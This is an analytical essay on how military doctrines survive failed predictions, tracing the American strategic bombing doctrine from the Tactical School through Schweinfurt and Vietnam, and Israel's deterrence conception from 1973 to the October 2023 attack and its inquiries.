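The doctrine took shape at the Air Corps Tactical School at Maxwell Field, Alabama, which trained many of the American air commanders of the Second World War. Its teachers drew on Giulio Douhet, Hugh Trenchard and Billy Mitchell, who had argued after the First World War that bombers were the best means of winning the next one. Haywood Hansell, who taught at the school from 1935 to 1938, later summarised its theory in five propositions. *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine* (McMullen, 2001) reproduces them: (1) a modern country depends on industrial systems to arm its forces and supply its people; (2) each system has critical points, which bombers can hit accurately enough to bring the system down; (3) massed bombers can get through the defences without unacceptable losses; (4) by destroying well-chosen targets, they can fatally weaken the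 enemy and bring victory; and (5) if the enemy still resists, an air force may attack its cities as a last resort.

The theory makes three predictions that evidence could contradict:

1. Large formations of bombers can reach their targets by day without fighter escort, at an acceptable cost.
2. Precise attacks on a few vital industries can disable an enemy's economy.
3. An enemy whose economy has collapsed will give up.

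Each prediction is hard to test until the one before it has come true. If the bombers can't reach the factories, nobody learns how losing those factories would have affected the economy. The core belief, in Lakatos's sense, was that an air force can win a war by wrecking a country's vital industries. The claim about escorts was a supporting assumption that airmen could give up while keeping the rest.

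They also had a reason to want the core belief to be true. The Air Corps was then a branch of the army, and Clodfelter (1987) points out in *Air Power and Limited War* that a force that could win wars by itself had a strong claim to become a separate service.

### Schweinfurt

In August 1942, twelve B-17 bombers opened the American bombing campaign with a raid on railway yards at Rouen in northern France. Spitfires escorted them, and all twelve returned. Ira Eaker, who commanded the bombers, thought it was too early to say whether they could fly deep into enemy territory without escort. By October his crews had still not bombed Germany, but he had made up his mind. According to Correll (2010), in *The Cost of Schweinfurt*, Eaker held that the B-17, with its twelve heavy machine guns, could cope with German fighters if it flew in close formation, and that a large force could attack targets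 anywhere in Germany without escort and "without excessive losses".

Eaker also needed results to preserve his command after January 1943. At the Casablanca conference that month, Winston Churchill persuaded Franklin Roosevelt to merge the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, into the British night campaign. According to *Schweinfurt Raids and the Pause in Daylight Strategic Bombing* (Grabow, 2008), Eaker flew to Casablanca and won more time.

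The US Eighth Air Force sent 376 B-17s into Germany on 17 August 1943. Of these, 146 went to the Messerschmitt aircraft factory at Regensburg and 230 to Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town whose factories made about half of Germany's ball bearings. Their escorts ran short of fuel and turned back near the German border. German fighters then attacked in force, and the Air Force lost 60 bombers, 16% of those sent.

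Grabow describes three justifications that circulated after the raid. It had done heavy damage to both targets, the gunners had shot down a great many German fighters, and bad weather had kept the Eighth Air Force from sending the single force of 300 bombers it thought necessary for self-defence. The first was partly true, although the Eighth Air Force had little means of checking it. The second was badly wrong. Bomber crews claimed 288 fighters, but German records showed a loss of 27. The crews overcounted because several gunners would fire at the same aircraft and each would claim it. Their claims implied that the Germans had lost nearly five fighters for every bomber shot down, when the Eighth Air Force had in fact lost about two bombers for every fighter.

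The weather was a better excuse. Fog had kept the Schweinfurt force on the ground for about five hours, so it arrived long after the Regensburg force, and the German pilots had time to land, refuel and rearm. Blaming the fog changed a supporting assumption, and the explanation could be tested because it implied that a force of about 300 that kept to its plan should suffer much lighter losses.

On 14 October the Eighth Air Force sent 291 B-17s across the coast towards Schweinfurt. The Germans shot down 60 of them, more than 20%. The National WWII Museum's *'Black Week'* adds five that crash-landed in England and 12 that were too badly damaged to repair, for a total of 77. A believer in the doctrine could still have objected that the bombers were not really a single force, because they flew in two divisions about 30 miles apart. Grabow reports that leaders at first reacted much as they had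 in August.

The monthly statistics changed their minds. Unescorted bombers had suffered seven times the losses of escorted ones and two and a half times the damage. Unescorted missions also went deeper and spent longer under attack, but distance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Eighth Air Force was losing about a third of its heavy bombers each month. Crews had to complete 25 missions before they could go home, and they put their chance of doing so at 7%. A constant loss of 10% per mission gives the same figure (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07), and planners had expected to lose 10% on the October raid. The actual loss on that raid was 20%, and at that rate the chance of completing 25 missions would have been about 0.4%.

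For the rest of 1943 the Eighth Air Force attacked only targets its fighters could reach, and it did not return to Schweinfurt until February 1944. By then it had the P-51 Mustang, which could fly to the most distant targets and fight there. Commanders had also stopped requiring the escorts to stay with the bombers and told them to seek out German fighters. In effect, the airmen had abandoned the first prediction about four months after the evidence turned against it, counting from the first Schweinfurt raid to the arrival of the Mustang.

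They kept the core belief, and the October losses gave them no compelling reason to abandon it. Correll still argues that Schweinfurt discredited neither precision bombing nor the choice of bottleneck industries as targets. In his view, two raids had badly hurt ball-bearing production, but the Eighth Air Force could not sustain the further raids needed to finish the job. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, agreed after the war that the Allies had thrown away a success. This defence is legitimate as far as it goes, because failing to reach the target often enough is little evidence of what repeated attacks would have done. The second prediction also remained untested.

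### Was the mistake foreseeable?

Gene Pfeffer, writing for Warfare History Network, defends the airmen given what they could have known at the time. When the school developed its theory, a leading fighter had an open cockpit, fixed landing gear and light guns, and could hardly keep up with a B-17. Engineers judged that any fighter carrying enough fuel to accompany the bombers would be too heavy to beat a defending fighter. Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, told Churchill the same thing. The Germans had built a long-range escort, the Messerschmitt 110, but it performed so badly over England that it needed to be escorted itself.

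The theorists also knew nothing of radar, which Britain and the United States were developing in secret. They expected bombers to arrive undetected, or to meet defenders only near the target. Hansell later called this "probably a fortunate ignorance". He thought that if they had known defenders could detect an approaching raid and mass against it, they would probably have judged the offensive's expected losses too high.

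Pfeffer's defence is persuasive for the mid-1930s but weaker for the early 1940s. In August 1940 the British showed American observers how radar directed their fighters. The British and German air forces had both abandoned daylight bombing because of their losses. American leaders replied that the B-17 was tougher, had more and heavier guns, and would fly in larger formations. These were real differences, but only combat could show whether they were large enough. If engineers thought a good escort impossible, that was as much a reason to doubt deep daylight raids as to fly them unescorted.

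Some airmen had doubts. In 1940 Harold George, a bomber advocate, told Henry "Hap" Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, that bombers would need protection, though he envisioned a heavily armed bomber as the escort rather than a small fighter. The Army Air Forces built such a bomber, the YB-40, and it failed. In June 1943, two months before the first Schweinfurt raid, Arnold demanded a long-range escort in Europe by the following January. He had therefore begun to revise the assumption that bombers could defend themselves while his crews were still flying missions that depended on it.

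### What the Survey found

In September 1944 Roosevelt asked for an impartial, expert study of what bombing had done to Germany. Franklin D'Olier, an insurance executive, led the resulting United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which had a staff of 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the lawyer George Ball. Teams followed the front line into Germany, collected records, inspected several hundred plants and cities, questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders, and wrote some 200 reports. They could not visit targets in territory held by the Soviet Union.

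Everyone involved knew the findings would matter after the war. The Army Air Forces wanted independence, and the Navy had its own budget to protect. McMullen, himself an Air Force officer, examined the charge of bias and concluded that the findings were based on fact.

One failed prediction concerned accuracy. Before the war, crews on practice ranges had learned to bomb so precisely that people spoke of hitting a pickle barrel. Over Germany, only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, although the figure reached 70% in February 1945. Cloud, smoke, flak and the need to fly in formation made the bombing less accurate. How much the inaccuracy mattered depended on the target.

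| Target | Effect on output | Effect on the war |
|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings, from August 1943 | Schweinfurt fell to 35% of its earlier level in September 1943, but production had recovered by autumn 1944 | None that the Survey could measure on essential war production |
| Aircraft factories, to early 1944 | Fell in late 1943, then rose to 39,807 aircraft in 1944, against 15,596 in 1942 | German fighters suffered heavy losses opposing the escorted raids |
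| Cities, before autumn 1944 | A moderate setback, then recovery within a few weeks | No substantial effect on war production; morale fell |
| Synthetic oil plants, from May 1944 | Fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September | Pilots went untrained and tanks stood without fuel |

German armaments output tripled under Speer, a rise that critics of bombing often cite, but it might have risen even faster without the raids. The Survey recognised this and studied ten bombed cities in detail, finding that their industry soon recovered. Spare capacity explains much of the recovery. Germany had not fully mobilised its economy before the defeat at Moscow, and even later many factories worked a single shift. They had spare machines, and bombs that knocked down a building often left the machine tools inside usable. The Germans also split up their aircraft plants, redesigned equipment to use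 fewer scarce bearings, and drew on stocks.

Oil was different because the synthetic plants were too large and complex to disperse quickly, and because the bombers kept coming back. The Leuna plant was typical. Thousands of workers had it partly running again ten days after the first attack, and they kept repairing it over the following months. The Allies attacked it 22 times and held it to an average of 9% of capacity. By early 1945 the Germans had massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Soviet army, but the tanks had no petrol, so the Soviets overran them. The attacks also cut supplies of nitrogen for explosives, and by the end of the war the Germans were packing shells partly with rock salt.

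The Survey's findings on transport also favoured the bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* reports the Survey's argument that bombing had a catastrophic effect on Germany's economy and transport system, with fatal results for the armed forces. The second prediction was therefore partly right. Bombing could cripple an industrial economy if the attackers chose targets that the enemy could neither spread out nor replace, and had the strength to hit them again after each repair. This claim is narrower than what the Tactical School taught, but it is a useful revision because it distinguishes targets that should resist attack from those that should not.

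The attack on aircraft factories failed in its stated purpose, yet the German air force never seriously challenged the Allies again, because its fighters rose to defend the factories and had to fight the Allies' new escort fighters. The doctrine had not predicted this, and its original form had held that escorts were unnecessary.

As for the third prediction, bombing did lower German morale. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and the Survey judged that they would have voted to leave the war well before the end if they could. But they lived in a police state and had no such vote, and most went on working. After the Hamburg raids of July and August 1943, Speer warned Hitler that more attacks like them might end the war quickly, but no later raid caused the same shock. Germany surrendered after Allied armies had invaded it from both sides, as Allied strategy intended. Japan surrendered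 before an invasion, but only after a naval blockade, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, so supporters of bombing could not credit conventional raids with that result either.

Readers with different views of bombing could all find support in the Survey. According to McMullen, the post-war Air Force, which became independent in 1947, adopted some of the Survey's recommendations and not others, though he admits that few documents link the Survey to any particular change. The service did not publish an official doctrine until 1953 or 1954. Its admirers have best remembered the Survey's favorable findings. In 2009, for example, the Air Force Association's magazine presented the summary report under the title *Airpower Was Decisive*.

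The Survey itself had warned that what worked in Europe might not work "under other circumstances and other conditions". Twenty years later, American planners applied the doctrine to North Vietnam, which had hardly any industry. Drew (1986), in *Rolling Thunder 1965*, finds that the doctrine still rested on two assumptions that had held in the war against Germany: that the United States would fight to destroy an enemy's ability to wage modern war, and that the enemy would be a modern industrial state.

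### The Sigma games

In early 1964 South Vietnam's government was losing to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents supported by North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that if the United States credibly threatened to bomb the North's factories, the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, would call off the insurgents because he now had "an industrial complex to protect". This strategy of coercion by graduated pressure kept the Tactical School's belief about vital industries. But the school had wanted to destroy the factories, while Rostow hoped that the fear of losing them would be enough.

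Rostow's own department tested the idea. Robert Johnson of the planning staff led an interagency group that reported in March. Harold Ford, who helped write the CIA's estimates on Vietnam, describes its findings in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The group concluded, with some qualifications, that bombing would not work. It reasoned that North Vietnam cared more about controlling the whole country than about its few factories, and would therefore endure the attacks and escalate in response. The group also warned that the United States would find it hard to stop a bombing campaign without losing prestige.

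The US Joint Chiefs of Staff then used a war game, Sigma I-64, to examine whether American air strikes on the North could keep South Vietnam from collapsing. From 6 to 9 April 1964, mostly mid-ranking officers and officials played the two sides, and a control group directed the game. The American team, which included some firm believers in air power, bombed heavily. North Vietnam withstood the bombing and increased its military pressure on the South. By the end, the American team could either expand the war and risk Chinese intervention or begin to back down and lose credibility. Curtis LeMay, who had led the bombers to Regensburg in 1943 and was now head of the Air Force, attended the final review and furiously claimed that the game was rigged.

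The Joint Chiefs repeated the game in September, this time with senior officials as players, and got a similar result. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, a Los Angeles Times report, gives Robert Johnson's later account of a game from the late summer of 1964, probably this one. Earle Wheeler, one of the country's most senior generals, led the team that played North Vietnam and responded to the bombing by pouring troops into the South. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

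Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, studied the whole series of wargames, which ran from 1962 to 1967. They found that games with different scenarios, rules and players led to the same lesson, that bombing would fail to break the North and a limited war would turn into a long one. In 1962, the team playing the communists explained that it aimed to win even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to aim only at not losing.

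Intelligence analysts reached much the same view. In November 1964 an intelligence panel told a working group drawing up bombing options that North Vietnam's economy was overwhelmingly agricultural and that many villages could largely support themselves. Wrecking the country's factories and transport would cripple its industry and restrict its army, but would not greatly change most people's lives. The panel thought Hanoi would probably accept some damage in a test of wills. Its judgement covered extensive destruction as well as a few warning strikes.

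LeMay had a point about the games, even if he put it badly. American players decided how North Vietnam would respond, so a game could only show what Americans thought Hanoi would do. The games and the estimates were also not fully independent, since intelligence officers took part in both. But Wheeler was no CIA sceptic, and the results held up with different players. The forecasts showed that Rostow's theory depended on a guess about what Ho valued most, and that many of the people best placed to judge that guess thought it was wrong, though this did not prove that bombing would fail.

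### Why officials went ahead

Some officials took the warnings seriously. George Ball, a former director of the bombing Survey who was now under-secretary of state, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks that a recent war game had shown were ineffective. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page critique of the policy. Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, dismissed it as a diversion from the question of how to win.

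According to Schneider and Ganz, LeMay, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara attacked the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to air power. McNamara thought they put too much emphasis on human emotions and too little on rational calculations of damage. He was assuming that Hanoi would weigh the damage as he did, which was what the games were supposed to test.

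It is less clear what President Lyndon Johnson knew. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president. Robert Johnson said he had been assured that his report was read at the highest levels, and he thought the president had probably seen it. Ford remembers the report as closely held and having no effect.

Earlier estimates had also been filtered. An intelligence draft of 1962–63 described South Vietnam's "very great weaknesses". John McCone, the director of the CIA, sent it back and told the analysts to consult people who really knew the country. The people they consulted were optimistic officials who were running the policy. The final version, of April 1963, stated that the communist advance had been blunted. Less than four weeks later, riots in Hue began the crisis that brought down South Vietnam's president. McCone later expressed regret. Intelligence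 also sometimes came too late. The president asked for a view of the domino theory in June 1964, about ten weeks after it had become official policy, and the analysts politely disagreed with it.

Self-deception and bureaucratic habit surely played a part, but the officials also faced a real difficulty. South Vietnam was collapsing, it was an election year, and they believed that American standing everywhere depended on the outcome. The critics offered no plan that would save the South. Robert Johnson admitted that his group could not suggest one, and said that policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement likely to lead to an early communist takeover. In late 1964, bombing seemed to be the only remaining option that did not require a large American army.

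### Too gradual, or the wrong war?

The working group had considered reprisal raids, a "fast squeeze" of sudden, intensive bombing, and a "slow squeeze" of gradually increasing strikes. Johnson chose the slow squeeze, which was named Rolling Thunder and ran from March 1965 to the end of October 1968. Washington kept tight control of the targets, partly for fear of bringing in China or the Soviet Union, and halted the bombing several times to see whether Hanoi would negotiate. The United States still sent the large army. Drew concludes that the campaign neither persuaded North Vietnam to stop supporting the war in the South nor destroyed its ability to do so.

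Air commanders blamed civilians for applying force too slowly, putting the best targets off limits and giving the enemy time to build defences. *Gradual Failure* (Van Staaveren, 2002), the Air Force's own history of the first two years of the bombing, says in its foreword that the service had never operated with so many restraints to so little effect. McCone took a similar view in April 1965. The games had reduced his confidence in bombing, but he argued that the planned strikes were too modest to threaten anything vital to Hanoi. If the United States was going to bomb, he wanted it to do so suddenly and on a large scale.

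Drew and Clodfelter, both Air Force officers, thought the doctrine was also at fault. North Vietnam imported its weapons, so it had few factories worth bombing. Until 1968 the communists in the South fought mainly as guerrillas and needed few supplies from outside. Bombing industry and supply lines could therefore deprive them of little, even if every raid succeeded. Drew adds that the intensive campaign the military wanted might not have changed the result. Clodfelter also blames Johnson's restrictions, disagreement among civilians about the campaign's purpose, inefficient military management, and monsoons that hampered flying for half of each year.

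Both explanations are partly true, but they have different consequences for the doctrine. If the bombing failed because it was too gradual, the core belief survives, and the next president only has to let the Air Force bomb heavily from the start. Rolling Thunder is then evidence against Johnson's policy, but it is not evidence about whether bombing an enemy's vital industries can make it give up. If the bombing failed because North Vietnam was the wrong type of enemy, the doctrine should be limited to industrial states and conventional armies, and commanders should not expect much from it elsewhere.

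The first explanation has some merit, since restraints on targets can weaken a campaign. But in 1968 nobody had fought the campaign that its supporters said would have worked, and the limited evidence on heavier bombing went against them. The American team in Sigma I-64 had escalated a long way without success, and the intelligence panel had doubted that even widespread destruction would break Hanoi's will. To make their explanation a progressive revision, supporters needed an intensive campaign that worked, and two campaigns in 1972 seemed to meet that requirement.

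### The bombing of 1972

In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with conventional forces. President Richard Nixon responded with the bombing campaign Linebacker I, which lasted from May to October, and followed it with Linebacker II, eleven days of heavy raids in December. In January 1973 North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in Paris. Many air commanders believed the December raids had vindicated their doctrine and that the same kind of bombing in 1965 would have won the war.

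Clodfelter agrees that the bombing helped Nixon but rejects the conclusion. Nixon had far more modest aims than Johnson, and almost everything else about the war had changed too.

| | Rolling Thunder, 1965–68 | Linebacker campaigns, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| American aim | A stable, independent, non-communist South Vietnam | Withdrawal without an imminent communist takeover |
| How the communists fought | Mainly as guerrillas until 1968, with little need for outside supplies | A conventional invasion |
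| Political limits | Tight, partly from fear of Chinese or Soviet intervention | Looser, after Nixon's diplomacy with both powers |
| Weapons | Less accurate bombs | Guided "smart" bombs |
| Weather | Monsoons hampered flying for six months a year | The invasion came just before the best flying months |

The comparison can't show which change made the difference. Someone who thinks Rolling Thunder was too gradual would expect heavier bombing to do better in 1972. So would someone who thinks it was the wrong war for bombing, because by then the North was fighting with tanks, and an army with tanks needs fuel, ammunition and roads. The 1972 result is therefore about equally likely under either view. An intensive campaign against a guerrilla enemy would have been a much better test, but the United States never bombed the North that hard while the war in the South was mainly a guerrilla one.

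The 1972 campaigns are evidence against the view that bombing could achieve nothing in Vietnam. It is harder to say whether they made Hanoi sign the peace agreement, because the Americans were already leaving and China and the Soviet Union were improving their relations with Washington. Clodfelter had no access to the records of North Vietnam's leaders, which he thought would show most clearly what the bombing had achieved.

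The Tactical School had predicted that bombing would make an enemy give up its war aims. Even if the raids produced the agreement, North Vietnam did not give up its aims. The agreement left its troops in the South, and in 1975 its army took Saigon. Air commanders who called December 1972 a vindication also applied a double standard. They dismissed Rolling Thunder as an unfair test because Johnson had restricted it, but accepted Linebacker II even though Nixon was asking much less of Hanoi than Johnson had.

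## What did Israel change after its deterrence doctrine failed?

In October 1973 and October 2023, Israel's intelligence services thought a major attack unlikely until hours before it began. Nobody could deny afterwards that they had been wrong, so Israel's leaders could not say, as American airmen could after Vietnam, that their doctrine had never had a fair test. Israelis still disagree about which of their beliefs the attacks refuted.

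### The conception of 1973

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, based the country's defence on three pillars. Deterrence would make wars rare, early warning would give Israel time to call up its reservists, and the army would then win quickly. By 1973 early warning depended on a theory, which Israelis still call "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

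For a while the conception was probably true. Israel's good sources in Cairo reported that President Anwar Sadat thought he needed long-range aircraft to attack. The conception was also falsifiable, since Egypt could attack without them, and in late 1972 Sadat decided to do so. He planned a limited war in which anti-aircraft missiles would protect his troops near the Suez Canal, but Israeli analysts kept watching for the aircraft.

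Israeli analysts then explained away one warning after another. In the spring of 1973, Military Intelligence dismissed signs of an attack. The chief of staff prepared for one anyway, but none came, which made the analysts look right. In September, King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army was in position to attack. Analysts thought Egypt was building up forces along the Suez Canal for an exercise, and that Syria was building up its own because it feared Israel. Even after the Soviet Union began flying out its advisers' families shortly before the war, the head of Military Intelligence still thought war improbable. Israel received a firm warning from a spy only on the night before the attack of 6 October.

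The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its first report, in April 1974, recommended removing the chief of staff, the head of Military Intelligence and several other officers. It cleared Meir of direct responsibility, but she resigned within days amid public anger. The commission also objected that a single organisation produced the national intelligence estimate. Israel then strengthened research at the Foreign Ministry and at the Mossad, its foreign intelligence agency, and Military Intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own conclusions.

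These reforms changed who judged the evidence but left Ben-Gurion's three pillars in place. They were a sensible remedy if the conception had survived because too few people could challenge it.

### Why Israel thought Hamas was deterred

Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, fought an 11-day war with Israel in May 2021. Israeli aircraft attacked Hamas's tunnels, and the army concluded that the group had suffered heavy losses and would not risk a major attack, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Aharon Haliva, then the army's head of operations, predicted five years of quiet.

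Hamas seems to have drawn the opposite lesson. In *Israel's National Security Concept*, published in 2025 by the Tel Aviv think tank INSS, retired colonel Shimon Arad argues that the air strikes did limited damage. Israel had also avoided sending in ground troops, so Hamas inferred that Israel was the side afraid to fight, and that it could survive whatever Israel did from the air. The war was supposed to deter Hamas, but it left Hamas expecting less harm from attacking Israel than it had expected before.

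Haliva's prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong. In August 2022 Israel fought in Gaza again, against a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, and Haliva stood by his prediction. Hamas stayed out of that round and another in May 2023. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited its absence from both as proof that "we have changed the deterrence equation". But Hamas would also have stayed out if it was saving its forces for a surprise attack, so its absence was little evidence either way. There was better evidence against Netanyahu's claim. Arad notes that the intervals between rounds had not grown longer, and that the attacks from Gaza had become heavier and reached further each time.

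The Israeli army later found that Hamas had prepared systematically for war since 2016 and had used deception to strengthen Israel's belief that ceasefire deals were keeping it calm, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. Israel let Qatar send millions of dollars to Gaza. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, thought Hamas was trying to stir up violence in the West Bank, not to invade from Gaza. In 2022 Hamas's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, wrote to its Gaza leader, Yahya Sinwar, that the destruction of Israel was "a realistic scenario".

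The belief that Hamas was deterred also suited the government. Arad describes a policy of leaving Hamas in charge of Gaza to weaken the Palestinian Authority, its rival in the West Bank. That policy made sense only if Hamas showed restraint. Ministers who doubted that Hamas was deterred would have had to rethink their whole approach to the Palestinians.

### A plan that looked unrealistic

Israel obtained one version of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and another in 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). The army named the plan "Jericho Wall", and Military Intelligence dismissed it as unrealistic. The worst case the army's Southern Command considered was about 70 attackers crossing the border in two places. On 7 October 2023, more than 5,000 crossed through 114 breaches in the fence. They and those who followed them killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

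Some officers had taken the plan seriously. At a General Staff meeting in July 2022, Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman ordered preparations for a war based on it, but Zitun reports that no action followed. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff on the day of the attack, first heard of the plan two weeks into the war.

At the same meeting, Finkelman had reasoned that Hamas could achieve surprise only if Israel mistook its preparations for an exercise or for a reaction to a feared Israeli attack. By October 2023 he led Southern Command. According to the journalist Ronen Bergman, Finkelman gave the same two explanations for Hamas's raised alert at three o'clock on the morning of the attack.

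Another sign that night was that Hamas had switched on 45 Israeli SIM cards in Gaza over the two days before the attack. The Shin Bet noticed but was reassured because a similar number had been switched on at the same time the year before. Zitun reports that Hamas had originally meant to invade during the Jewish holidays of autumn 2022 and then put it off. The previous year's activations may therefore have been part of an earlier attempt at the same attack.

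Each explanation was plausible by itself, but part of the mistake was judging the signs one at a time. The army counted at least ten warning signs in the two years before the war. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% chance of invasion, and each sign is 1.5 times as likely to appear if an invasion is coming as if one isn't. One sign raises the chance only to about 1.5%, which is easy to ignore. Ten independent signs multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and raise the chance to roughly 37%. The real signs were surely not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but even a 5% chance would have justified more troops on the border.

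### What the inquiries found

The army published its findings in February 2025. Shoval (2025), in *The verdict is clear*, counts 77 reports by 238 investigators and records the criticism that the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself. The reports described an army that trusted its border barrier, regarded Hamas as a secondary threat and had no plan for a surprise invasion. The belief that Hamas did not want a large war was deeply entrenched, and "there was no systematic effort to challenge it", although Israel had created a unit after 1973 to challenge such beliefs.

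The Shin Bet released a summary of its own inquiry in March. The agency admitted that it had never turned the captured plans into a usable warning, and that it had few spies in Gaza after Hamas exposed an Israeli operation there in 2018. It also blamed the government's policy of trying to buy calm, which it said had allowed Hamas to arm on a massive scale, partly with the Qatari money. Qatar denied that its aid went to Hamas. Netanyahu's office replied that the head of the Shin Bet should have woken the prime minister on the night of the attack.

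The new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, asked a committee of former officers under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, to judge the army's inquiries. The committee reported in November 2025. According to the Jewish Chronicle, it reviewed 25 inquiries and found that ten were professional and thorough, ten established the facts without identifying the failures or the changes needed, and five were unsatisfactory. Israel National News lists six causes of the disaster that the committee identified. The first was a gap between the army's picture of Hamas and the real threat, and another was the failure to deal with "Jericho Wall".

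One of the army's main inquiries concluded that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. The Turgeman committee disagreed, finding that the army had plenty of good information and that professional analysis of it should have led to an alert. The disagreement affects whether the army needs better spies or better ways of questioning its own beliefs. The captured plan and the SIM cards support the committee's finding. The inquiry's conclusion is correct only if it means that nobody knew the date.

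The committee also found that the army did not change its readiness or deployment when senior officers warned in 2023 that events inside Israel were weakening its deterrence. An organisation that believes in deterrence should reinforce its borders when warned that deterrence is weakening.

Zamir dismissed some senior officers and reprimanded others (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). The Turgeman committee thought nobody had properly investigated the handling of "Jericho Wall", so the army put a retired general in charge of a new inquiry into it. Defence Minister Israel Katz then ordered a review of the committee's own work.

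None of the army's inquiries covered the government. In early 2024 Halevi wanted outsiders led by Shaul Mofaz, a former defence minister, to investigate. According to The Jerusalem Post, Netanyahu allowed an inquiry only once Mofaz was no longer involved and its scope was limited to serving officers, because he feared that a wider one would harm him. The Turgeman committee did not examine dealings between the army and ministers either. Yet generals and ministers had both believed that Hamas was deterred, and each group had reasons to welcome hearing this from the other.

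### The commission Israel has not appointed

The Agranat Commission published its first findings within six months of the 1973 war. More than three years after 7 October 2023, Israel has no comparable body. A state commission of inquiry can compel witnesses to testify, and its recommendations can end political careers. Yonatan (2026) explains in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* that the government decides whether to create a commission, but the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members.

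Those appointments are the main point of dispute. Netanyahu first said an investigation should wait until the war ended. In March 2025 he said he wanted an objective commission, not one whose conclusions were "already written in advance". His government's plan to weaken the judiciary had led to a fight with the Supreme Court, so he had some reason to expect his voters to distrust the court's appointees. But he had been prime minister for most of the years in question, and if politicians controlled the appointments, people under investigation could choose their investigators.

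His coalition proposed a bill for a six-member panel, which parliament would try to appoint with the support of 80 of its 120 members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gov't to High Court*. The bill passed its first reading in July 2026. After an election on 27 October, Gadi Eisenkot, a former chief of staff who had promised a state commission, tried to form a government.

On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to set up a state commission of inquiry into October 7. The bill still needed three more readings, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). The commission would have five members and a year to publish an interim report. Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* reports that it would cover events from the end of the 2014 Gaza war to January 2026.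 That period includes the years in which the belief about Hamas took hold.

On 4 December, as part of an offer to share power with Eisenkot, Netanyahu said for the first time that he would accept a state commission, provided both sides agreed on the judge who would lead it. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026) reports that Eisenkot's party thought the offer was inconsistent with what Netanyahu's side had said in private. Eisenkot had until 6 December to form a government, with a possible 14-day extension.

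### Attack before the enemy is ready

Israel began to replace the doctrine without waiting for a commission. Under the new approach, instead of relying on threats and warnings, it would destroy enemy forces while they were still being built and hold buffer zones on the far side of its borders. No government has published this as a doctrine. *The New Security Strategy* (Shelah, 2026), one of the fullest accounts, reconstructs it from speeches, articles and military operations. Shelah is an opponent and a former member of parliament's defence committee.

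The supporters he quotes differ on how far Israel should go. Efraim Inbar, a strategy scholar, argues that deterrence, early warning and containment have all failed, and he wants a larger army, stronger border defences and pre-emptive strikes. Zamir said in July 2026 that the army now removes threats in advance and creates demilitarised zones in enemy territory. Yiftah Ron Tal, a retired general, describes Netanyahu's approach as continuous fighting to stop anyone around Israel from building any capability that could be used against it. Eyal Fecht and Itay Haiminis, two officers who write on military theory, go furthest. They want Israel to use force and other means to reshape the region's institutions, and they ask Israelis to accept war as a permanent part of life.

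The best argument for prevention, drawn from the inquiries of 2025, is that enemies can hide or fake their intentions, as Hamas did for years, more easily than they can hide an army. The Israeli army's investigators criticised analysts for studying what Hamas wanted and neglecting what it could do. If Israel had destroyed Hamas's assault force in 2022, it would not have needed to know what Sinwar was thinking. Israel had long applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons, and in 1981 it bombed an Iraqi reactor before Iraq could use it to make a bomb. Supporters of prevention would extend that reasoning to conventional forces.

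Hamas's capabilities were not obvious either. Southern Command expected 70 attackers, although Israel had a Hamas plan for an attack by thousands in its files. Israel would still need accurate estimates under a policy of attacking every build-up, because no army can attack everything at once. To choose its targets, it would depend on the judgement of the same intelligence services that had ranked Gaza as a secondary threat.

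### Was the old doctrine wrong, or badly applied?

Shelah denies that the old doctrine caused the disaster. He argues that Ben-Gurion's strategy explicitly included preventive strikes and never called for restraint. In his account, Israel left Hamas alone because its leaders had chosen to use it to maintain calm and to counter the Palestinian Authority. The defence then collapsed because the troops along the Gaza border were outnumbered eight to one and performed badly. He sees the same pattern in 1973, when Israel planned to meet 600 Syrian tanks on the Golan Heights with 100 of its own.

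He adds that Israel was already practising prevention. For a decade before 2023, it had struck its enemies' weapons in what it called the campaign between wars, mainly to keep advanced weapons from Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed militia in Lebanon. Shelah thinks this made the surprise more likely, because intelligence officers spent their time finding targets and lost the skill of noticing how an enemy was changing. If he is right, more prevention could make the next surprise harder to foresee.

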